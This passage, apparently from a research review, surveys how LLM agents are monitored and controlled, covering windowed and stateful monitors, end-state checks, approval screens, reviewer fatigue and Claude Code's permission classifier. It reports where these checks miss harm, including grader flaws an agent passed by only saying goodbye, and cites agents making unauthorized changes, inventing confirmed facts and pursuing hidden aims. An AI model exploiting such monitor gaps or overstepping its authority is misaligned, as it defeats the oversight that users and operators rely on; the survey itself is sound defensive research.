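Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps is the best length and that a longer history dilutes the signal. The evidence for a gain from the first few steps is reasonable, but the evidence for a loss beyond five is thin. Each timely share is based on fewer than 400 detections, so its margin of error is about five percentage points, more than the difference between 0.59 and 0.55. The runs are also too short to distinguish the two views well. Their lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 20 steps, and the first bad step can fall anywhere from the second to the second-to-last. Given those ranges, a window of five earlier steps covers every step before the first bad one in roughly three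 fifths of the bad runs. The monitor was also much less reliable on these runs, flagging 36% of the clean ones, and the comparison does not include a false-positive rate for each window.

Longer runs were harder to judge even with the five-step window, where the timely share fell from 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20 steps.

Monitors that see more of a run also have to read more. A single-message monitor reads each message once, while a prefix monitor rereads the whole run so far at every check. In a run of 100 equally long messages with a check after each, the single-message monitor reads 100 messages in total, and the prefix monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. A monitor that sees the current message and the five before it reads 585. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not run after every message.

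A window avoids this overhead by dropping earlier steps, however important they are. A monitor with a six-step window can never connect step 12 with step 4. If it judges separate blocks of six steps instead of sliding the window forward one step at a time, it can't even connect step 6 with step 7.

The quotation-based monitor selects by content, so it can retain evidence from the beginning of a run. According to Pramod and colleagues, the researchers who devised this method had found that monitors often do better when they receive less information. The monitor's results in the Oxford benchmark are mixed. With Gemma 4, it had almost the same AUC on split requests as the prefix monitor that rates actions, and its timing was better. With Qwen3.6, its AUC was lower (0.919 against 0.962), and it failed to flag 46% of the harmful runs at a threshold set in advance. It also needs two model calls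 for every agent message, and the first still reads the full prefix.

### Risks that begin early and take effect later

Forgetting matters most when an early step makes a later one dangerous. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes cases deliberately built this way. The benchmark has 1,000 finished runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. In the delayed cases, something reusable, such as a permission or tool output, appears early in the run, and the agent misuses it later. The matching safe runs contain the same material, but the agent checks it or declines to act on it.

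Every monitor in this benchmark receives the finished run, but their accuracy on the delayed cases varied widely. GPT-5.4 scored 96%, ShieldAgent, a model trained to judge agents, scored 78%, and two other safety models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, scored 10% and 0%. The researchers used each safety model's own standard prompt. The prompts for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard ask for a verdict on only the last message in the conversation, while ShieldAgent's prompt asks about the assistant's behaviour overall. The low scores of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard therefore probably reflect what their prompts ask for at least as much as any inability to use a long record.

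The high scores should also be read with caution. Across all of *ATBench*, GPT-5.4 flagged 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but only 68.5% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe runs. A monitor that flags this many safe runs will catch many delayed failures without tracing them to their origin. When asked where the risk had entered an unsafe run, GPT-5.4 chose the right category in 33.6% of cases. When asked how the agent had gone wrong, it was right in 13.5% of cases, while people agreed with the reference labels in 67.3%. Of the 14 kinds of failure, wasteful use of time, computing or money is the closest to the accumulation in the running example.

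Because the runs are finished, these scores don't show whether a monitor would have raised the alarm while the agent was still working. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, used *ATBench* and another benchmark to study that question. Their system has a language model read the run and takes its internal activity at each step as input. A small network with a memory then combines the steps into an estimate

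qₜ = P(the whole run will turn out unsafe | steps 1 to t).

Training needs only a label for each complete run. In safe runs, every prefix should get a low estimate. In unsafe runs, training puts less weight on early prefixes than on later ones, since the first steps may contain no evidence yet. A simpler method is to label every prefix of an unsafe run unsafe. A system trained that way raised an alarm before the end of 87% of the unsafe runs, but only 57% of its early alarms were right. With the gradual weighting, the system raised an early alarm in 41% of the unsafe runs, and 76% of its early alarms were right.

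Li and colleagues measure how well the estimates separate unsafe runs from safe ones still under way, on a scale where 50 means no separation. On *ATBench*, their two versions scored 82.2 and 77.9, and the best existing monitor scored 62.9. Much of that lead depends on training on runs from the same source. When they trained the first version on *ATBench* and tested it on two other sets of runs, it scored 62.7 and 69.7, compared with 76.9 and 96.9 after training on those sets.

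They also tested a version that scores each step independently and then pools the highest scores. On finished runs, recall fell from 91.9% to 61.6%. The share of early alarms that were correct rose from 76% to 96%, and the separation score fell only from 77.9 to 76.1. The version without memory was therefore nearly as good at ranking partial runs but much less likely to raise an alarm. Some of the loss in recall may come from that difference and not from missing information. The description of each step is also meant to summarise what was known at that point in the run, so the test was not a pure single-step view.

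### Predicting harm from steps that look acceptable

Most of the harmful Oxford runs contain a recognisably harmful step. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) removes that evidence by giving the monitor only the part of a run before the first openly unethical action. The monitor must predict whether such an action is coming. The benchmark has 1,000 paired runs from areas such as law, politics and academic life, in which an agent does the same task either honestly or with a hidden aim. In one case, an agent prepares a university admissions round by publishing criteria, changing their weights and discussing which applicants suit which staff. Each of these steps is normal, but together they can prepare a biased selection.

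To check that single steps revealed little, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each one in isolation. It rated steps from the dishonest runs about as acceptable as steps from the honest ones, though slightly less so towards the end. When GPT-4o was given the hidden aim, it rated the dishonest steps about twice as consistent with that aim as the honest ones. Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to measuring a case in which the signal is in the combination of steps.

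People who read the whole prefix predicted the outcome with an average F1 of 0.907, and the open model Gemma 3 27B reached 0.839. Always predicting an unethical ending would score 0.667, because half the runs end that way. The safety models from the Qwen3Guard family scored between 0.175 and 0.261, so the full prefix was of little use to models trained to look for openly harmful content. Reasoning at length before answering usually lowered a model's score, by 0.208 on average for one of the larger Qwen3 models.

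The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-5 mini wrote both versions of every run, one with the hidden aim and one without. The researchers later replaced telltale phrases, but a monitor might still pick up differences in wording that an agent with a real hidden aim wouldn't produce. *PreAct-Bench* also concerns deliberate preparation, whereas an agent that drifts over budget has no hidden aim for its earlier steps to reveal.

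### Failures without an attacker

Agents also fail when nobody is trying to misuse them. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs with harmless instructions, working tools and honest feedback. The runs average 24 steps, more than those in *StepShield* or *ATBench*. The researchers created most of the 430 risky runs by taking safe runs and inserting one to three mistakes that could have serious consequences.

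The mistakes break five kinds of requirement, and a reviewer needs different information to detect each kind. An agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison has exceeded its instructions, which a reviewer can recognise from the request and the booking. An agent that submits a payment without confirming the recipient has skipped a necessary check, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing that no confirmation came earlier. In one run, the lookup for a hotel's address fails, and the agent then gives the user an address and calls it confirmed. The message looks fine by itself, but a reviewer who also sees the tool result just before it can tell that the agent invented the address, so a short window would be enough. In other cases, the agent forgets that it has already done something and does it again, and the first attempt may be many steps back.

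When it could read the finished run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones. Wang and colleagues then asked it to find the risky steps and identify the kind of mistake in each. They counted a location as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. The score fell to 45.88 with five broad kinds of mistake to choose from, and to 36.07 with twelve narrower ones. Some of the fall comes from naming the wrong kind of mistake at the right place. Still, an operator who learns only that a 24-step run went wrong doesn't yet know which payment to reverse or which message to correct.

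## Tests of rules with memory and of checks on the final state

The monitors in these benchmarks are mostly language models that judge each step by rereading some part of the run. A stateful check instead records relevant information during the run and applies rules to that record. In 2026, researchers tested stateful checks and checks on the outcomes of finished runs, using agents that handle files, payments and messages.

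### From a logged event to a verdict

Hossain and colleagues built a stateful monitor for cases like the invoice file that an agent tries to send to an auditor. Its recorder logs each tool call as it runs, including its actual arguments, the files and accounts involved, and the observed effects. The monitor never uses the agent's own description of what it did.

After each event, the monitor updates its list of resources, recipients and permissions, along with a graph of where each file came from. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

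L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This errs on the side of caution. The record may include some of those files even though the agent copied nothing from them, but it can't leave out a sensitive source.

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out what the action would do, given everything recorded so far. In the invoice case, the action would send the auditor a file derived from raw invoice rows. The monitor compares this effect with the user's instruction to send only summary totals and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In the version the researchers tested as a gate, both "violation" and "unknown" block the action.

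### How much the record contributes

The researchers tested the monitor on 24 pairs of scenarios held out from its development. One scenario in each pair contained an attack, and 16 of the 24 attacks could be recognized only by relating several steps. Two small open models served as agents, with five runs per scenario. The researchers replayed each run up to the first critical action, then continued it in two copies. In one copy, every action was approved. In the other, the monitor decided which actions could proceed.

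| Agent | Gate | Attack runs with unsafe effects | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

They then removed parts of the monitor one at a time. The recall figures below come from a separate set of scripted test points, and the last column comes from runs with the Llama agent.

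| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alerts | Attack runs with unsafe effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without file ancestry | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without cumulative state | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |

Removing the cumulative state cut recall from 86% to 20%. This is better evidence for the value of memory than a comparison between two different monitors, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But memory was not enough by itself. A monitor that had the full record but not the user's policy missed most of the violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

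The 80 test points are five scripted variants of each of 16 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent cases would. The researchers also designed the scenarios around the kind of violation that their monitor tracks. When they tried attacks adapted to the monitor, it detected 60 of the 80.

### When the record has gaps

When the monitor received only part of the event record, its recall on cumulative violations fell to 51 of 80. The number of attack runs with unsafe effects rose only from 6 to 8, because the gate also blocks actions it can't assess. This blocking also disrupted legitimate work, and the agent completed 76.7% of harmless runs, compared with 83.3% when the record was complete.

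An operator could instead let unknown actions through, which would save this work but also admit more violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. How often such cases would arise outside the experiment depends on how completely ordinary software reports its effects. They warn that real tools may not provide the complete, trusted record their monitor relies on.

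### Records that persist between runs

Wu and colleagues tested a system that keeps a record of safety information from one round to the next as an agent works in a loop. The record covers where each piece of work came from, which requests the system has rejected, whether anyone has altered the agent's memory, and how much risk has accumulated. The test used 200 ordinary tasks and five kinds of attack, for a total of 1,000 attacked episodes of ten rounds each.

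Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of episodes against the baselines, which included an unprotected agent and one whose safeguards reset after each round. They succeeded in 0.1% of episodes against the full system. The full system completed 96.9% of the matching clean tasks, compared with 97.4% for the unprotected agent.

These figures show that the system's components work as designed. Each kind of attack targeted one component, and when the researchers removed that component, the matching attacks succeeded almost every time. The result is weaker evidence of how the system handles attacks that nobody anticipated. Memory between rounds added much less in a separate set of tests, where the attacks left evidence within a single round. In those tests, safeguards that reset between rounds already held attack success to 6.2% or less, and the full system reduced it to zero.

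The researchers also tested the fading risk score from their earlier calculation, with the same starting value, factor and threshold. The score still blocked every attack after one quiet round, but attack success rose to 97.0% after two. A score that never faded blocked the attacks after one, two and four quiet rounds. However, the tested system could not clear this score once it was set, and in a test of the effect on ordinary work, it completed 0% of all tasks in clean runs. A usable version needs a procedure for someone with authority to lift the restriction.

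### Rules about earlier calls

Sapien and LeanGuard apply explicit rules to an agent's past tool calls. A rule in Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, can tie a refund to transactions that the agent has already listed. A rule can also contain a gap for a model to fill in later. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever is on an online to-do list, the model fills in the gap after the agent has fetched the list. For conditions that ordinary code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, the rule can include a single yes-or-no question for a language model.

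The researchers measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether any sequence of calls that the rules allowed would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien's rules excluded 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote the rules, while a plain list of permitted tools excluded 83% to 87%. The gap was larger on Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of turns and attacks mostly use tools that the task needs. Sapien excluded 64.6% of the 212 attacks on that benchmark, and the list excluded 32.4%.

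This comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory, because the list ignores both a call's arguments and what happened before it. A rule without memory that fixed the recipient in advance would also have beaten the list in some cases. Most of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, for example in a file it was supposed to create. A record of calls isn't enough to determine whether such text is harmful.

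Agents under Sapien's rules completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents. They completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo, and 43 of 80 runs on a subset of Toolathlon, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. The restricted agents were slower, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task instead of 548, mostly because a model had to write the rules first.

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, can limit its operators for past events to one customer, one order or one period of time, so looking up one order doesn't allow an agent to change another. LeanGuard also records each call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time refund while the outcome of its first attempt is unknown.

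The researchers ran each of five models on 278 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed records, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With the guard, they made none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that may be due to chance.

The two versions of the guard, with and without explanations, stopped 1,702 calls in total. In 411 of these, a required earlier event was missing, such as checking the customer's identity. This gives only a rough idea of how often history matters in this kind of work, because two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy account for 164 of the 411, and many of the other refusals also depended on history, since they concerned changes that the customer had not confirmed.

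In a second test, which attacked agents in seven business areas, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test's policy let agents read data but not change it. Telecom is a fairer test because its harmless tasks rarely require changing data. There, success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it did less to stop attacks that do their harm through the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it.

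### Permissions that run out or go stale

Rules with memory are harder to revise than simple lists. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example with two permissions that the software searches in order. The first allows one deletion of object B, and the second allows one deletion of object A, so an agent can legitimately delete A and then B. Widening the first permission to cover either object only adds authority, but it blocks this workflow, because deleting A now uses up the widened permission and leaves none for B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which was forbidden before.

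The researchers wrote a checker that certifies a revision if it still allows every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. It certified all 21 revisions in their test set that did so and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of times the agent may send a report from one to two preserves every old sequence, but it also allows a duplicate report.

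An approval can also be based on facts that have since changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared checking only at the time of the decision with checking the relevant facts again just before the action runs. The test included 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, given how each case ended up. With a single check, 15 of them had harmful effects outside the system, and with the second check only one did. That action was valid when the system released it but became harmful before it took effect. No check at release could have caught it, so someone had to reverse the effect afterwards.

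### Comparing the environment before and after

A simple outcome check tests whether the agent produced what the user asked for. Several benchmarks from 2026 also test what else changed. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers financial work in construction, resets its applications to a fixed state and takes a snapshot before the agent starts the task. It takes another snapshot afterward and checks the differences between the two against lists of required and forbidden changes.

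*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) divides the specification into obligations, which are changes the agent must make, and invariants, which are things that must stay as they were. For the task "mark all five unread invoice emails as read", the agent has to mark those five and leave every other message alone. Marking only four fails an obligation, and marking an unrelated message breaks an invariant. The check reads the data on the server, so a run doesn't pass just because the page wrongly shows "Saved". *STAGE-Claw* (2026) similarly counts a run as successful only if the agent has made the required lasting changes and preserved the relevant existing state.

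In the running example, comparing snapshots of the company's systems would show that $560 was gone, coverage had fallen by ten points, and three backup copies were missing. If the evaluator forbids every change the task doesn't call for, the run fails because of the missing backups, even though nobody wrote a rule about backups, which a counter would have needed. But the comparison has to include the place where the company stores its backups, and it runs only after the copies are gone.

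### Finished tasks with unauthorized changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents do the requested task and something extra. Its benchmark has 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and the user's requests are all harmless. In one, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set it had authority to make, the collateral damage is

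W \ A,

meaning everything in W that is not in A. A program computes this from the log of tool calls. It also replays the changes to determine whether the agent reached the goal, so the two verdicts are separate.

Eleven models each attempted every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included unauthorized changes. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem for clearly worded requests. In 45 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question, so the benchmark counted any change as unauthorized. Some of these tasks had no goal that the agent could fail to reach. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had authorized.

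How often a model reached the goal was a poor predictor of how often it overstepped. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Whether a change counts as helpful or unauthorized depends partly on policy. Human reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but they split on some others.

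Side effects can be far more serious than an extra comment. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create one user account with limited rights on a computer. The agent also changed the remote login settings for the whole system and turned on password logins for everyone. A test that checked only for the new account would have passed this run. The researchers found such cases by repeatedly rewording harmless requests until something went wrong, so their results show that these failures happen, but not how often.

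One unauthorized change can also spoil later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a case in which an agent altered a shared staff directory instead of searching it. Because of the altered entry, a message went to the wrong person, and the run then spent 81 turns waiting. The paper recommends counting changes outside the task's scope as well as measuring success at the end.

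### Judging the run, the end state or both

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares two judges that used the same model and the same list of harms. One read the full record of the agent's tool calls and its final message. The other could inspect the environment after the run but never saw the record. The table covers 127 runs that did real harm and on which both judges reached a verdict.

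| Environment | Both judges | End-state judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The end-state judge found 78% of the harms and the trajectory judge found 60%, but they missed harms in different runs. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a false one. The record of the run showed an ordinary write, and only the stored data showed that the user's card was gone. Most of the harms that only the trajectory judge found were cases in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but left the environment unchanged. People had labelled the harm in the desktop runs from the trajectories, which probably helped the trajectory judge on those runs.

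Flagging every run that either judge flags would catch 86% of the harms, but it would also combine the judges' false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 and the end-state judge raised 14. Giving one judge both the agent's record and access to the environment did not work as well. That judge missed more harms than the end-state judge and inspected less, averaging 12.6 tool calls on the desktop runs against the end-state judge's 24.1. It may have relied on the agent's record instead of inspecting the environment.

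The end-state judge had no snapshot from before the run, so in one case it couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted a file or the file had never existed. Comparing the states before and after the run would have shown which.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a judge that checks each step with one that is given only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The test used a simulated support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs into which software had inserted one fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the fault-free version of the same run, for example when the agent issued the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Each of the 300 faulty runs had such a fault-free version.

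The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean twins just as often, because it received the same text for both. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

The step judge flagged only 18% of cases with a different fault, an invented promise at the end of the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 50%, but it also flagged many of the clean twins. Subtracting each judge's flag rate on the clean twins leaves 16 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 18 for the step judge. Each fault sits in a single step, so the experiment doesn't test violations that build up over a run.

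### Right results by forbidden routes

Of the 300 faults in Mohammadi's test, 175 left the final outcome correct. The customer received the right refund, or the case went to a human as it should have. Even the most thorough check of the final records would pass all 175, because the failure lies in the steps the agent took to reach the outcome.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among runs that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench scored as successes. They used GPT-5 to judge each run on six points, including whether the agent followed company policy, described that policy accurately, and had done what it claimed. Across three models and two business areas, 27% to 78% of the reported successes failed on at least one point.

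This range covers more than forbidden actions, because a run also failed if the agent left a direct question unanswered or ignored a stated preference. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test. Other counts of violations need similar care, because breaking a rule doesn't necessarily change what happens to the customer. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), for example, 128 of 140 runs by Claude agents broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

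*AgentEval* (2026) reports a small comparison of two checks on 30 completed runs, in which no run succeeded by a forbidden route. A check of the goal alone and a check of the full set of requirements passed the same 23 runs. The goal check failed the other seven, while the full check failed two and marked five as unknown. In one run the agent asked for something it had no right to, but the environment blocked the request and nothing changed. How often agents reach a good result by a forbidden route therefore depends partly on how much their tools block.

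### Harm that is over, undone or elsewhere

An audit after the run can't prevent anything that happened during it. Wu and colleagues tested an audit at the end of the loop as one of their baselines, and attacks succeeded in 97.6% of episodes, the same rate as with no protection. This may not matter much for a deleted test file, which someone can restore, but an audit can only report the damage from a payment or an email.

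A total may leave out what an operator needs to know, even when it is used only as a report. *agent-risk* (2026) considers runs in which harm occurs at either step 1 or step 3, and the log records only that it occurred. A stricter gate that ends the run at step 2 would prevent the harm at step 3 but not the harm at step 1. Both kinds of run produce the same log, so the operator can't tell from it whether the new gate would help.

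A check on the final state can also miss harm if the agent reverses the visible change before the check runs. Suppose an agent makes a private folder public, lets another service copy the files, and then makes the folder private again. Snapshots from before and after would match, although strangers may now have the files. A log of events would contain both changes, and the method in *Task Success Is Not Enough* would count them too, because it lists every change the agent made instead of comparing two states.

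Other effects lie outside the state that the check reads. The browser tests that Setia and colleagues used came with fixed checks on the browser's profile, and none of them covered the website the agent was using. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) discusses effects that arrive late, when an agent requests a change before the run ends but a service carries it out only afterwards. If the evaluator inspects the state immediately, the result isn't final. If the service is shared, the change may also alter the next run. Waiting solves the first problem, but the second requires separate copies of the environment.

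A clean result is also weak evidence about the next run of the same task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that agents caused damage by chance, and that no task led to damage in every run. An agent could therefore pass an audit before release and later do harm on the same tasks. The paper argues for checking each run at the point where a change becomes permanent, and for inspecting the actual state instead of relying on the transcript.

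### Faults in the checker

A check on the final state can read the wrong state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database and runs the reference solution to get a result to compare with the agent's. It never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own score is unaffected because its software saves a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. But other software that later scored the run found the reference solution's result in the database instead of the agent's. In a test of this flaw, an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

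*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a different gap in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to add an entry, the software checks the format of the request and replies that the entry was successful, but it doesn't change any record. The grader then scores the agent's request, so it checks a single step even though it appears to check an outcome.

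## How people and classifiers approve actions in practice

Deployed products usually rely on a person who clicks "approve" or on a classifier to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. Either can approve a harmful action because the evidence against it is missing. A person can also approve one even with the evidence on the screen. Adding history to the prompt supplies missing evidence, but it gives a tired reviewer more to read.

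### Approvers who lack the evidence

Hossain and colleagues tested their four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. This gave 960 decisions, with 120 about unsafe requests and 120 about legitimate ones for each screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
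|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen shows the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare this information with the user's instruction, which appears on the same screen.

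Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. However, the third screen added both the log and the user's instruction, so the experiment can't isolate the log's effect.

The last two screens, the log and the stated consequence, contain the same facts. The evidence that stating the consequence helps is weaker. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the stated consequence than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no effect. The researchers didn't preregister the analysis.

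Even when the screen showed the consequence, participants approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations and 7 of 40 violations that were visible in the action itself. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, whichever screen they saw. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a chain that passes through several files. Participants had reason to be suspicious because half of the requests were malicious. Violations are rare in ordinary use, and people may pay less attention.

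### Reviewing a whole run

People given the record of a finished run also miss errors in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that use a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

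The second study compared ways of summarizing a run. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, while a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, including only two with wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But even with access to the whole run, participants who accepted wrong answers often judged it by whether its steps seemed sensible, explaining that the process looked reasonable.

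The researchers then built an interface that linked a specification to the full record. Twelve new participants used it for half of their tasks and the ordinary record for the other half. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 without it. When they recognized an error, it took them 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

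The green check marks next to the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if that was false. The statements on Hossain and colleagues' last screen avoid this problem because they come from recorded events.

Reviewers can also work hard without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A product that measured oversight by how often users open files or run tests would therefore overestimate it.

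### Approvers who stop looking

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943.

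Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. Fatigue doesn't explain why the refusal rate was low even early on. Testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk.

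Testers could recognize the planted command as dangerous without knowing what came before it. The study measured attention and did not directly measure cumulative harm. Still, people who overlook an obviously dangerous command seem unlikely to keep count of $40 purchases.

### Plans and pull requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes its intended work before starting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively. The difference may also be a reason to ask people to review larger units of work. In the running example, a user reviewing a plan to delete all three backup copies would see the whole loss and decide on it once, while three separate prompts would each show only one deletion.

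The difference has other explanations. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design or approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they find something dangerous. A direct test would hide the same harmful outcome in a plan for some users and in a series of prompts for others.

Reviewing larger units of work may not prevent attention from fading, either. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a software project, and it often combines the results of many actions. The researchers sorted 11,429 reviews by the reviewer's experience with agents' code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the lowest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the highest. Between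 the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, with 0.79 per review in the most experienced tenth compared with 1.01 in the least experienced. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, but they had no direct measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more and comment less. The approval rates also can't be compared with the 97% approval rate for commands, because many reviews neither approve a pull request nor ask for changes. The most experienced reviewers asked for changes in only 5.6% of reviews.

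### How Claude Code's classifier decides

According to the survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Claude Code's classifier is one such guardrail. It judges each action based on the user's messages and the agent's commands so far.

Anthropic described the system in March 2026. In the first stage, a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, a second stage reviews the same material, reasons in writing, and makes the final decision. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

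The classifier can see earlier commands, so it can catch some harm that no single command reveals. If the agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does, not just the command that starts it. When one command joins several others, the classifier judges them together.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The test set came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

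In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. The earlier messages that help the classifier infer what the user wants can also cause these errors.

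Anthropic varied how much history the classifier saw. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching unwanted actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly requested. More history didn't always improve the classifier's judgments, as in the laboratory comparisons of monitors.

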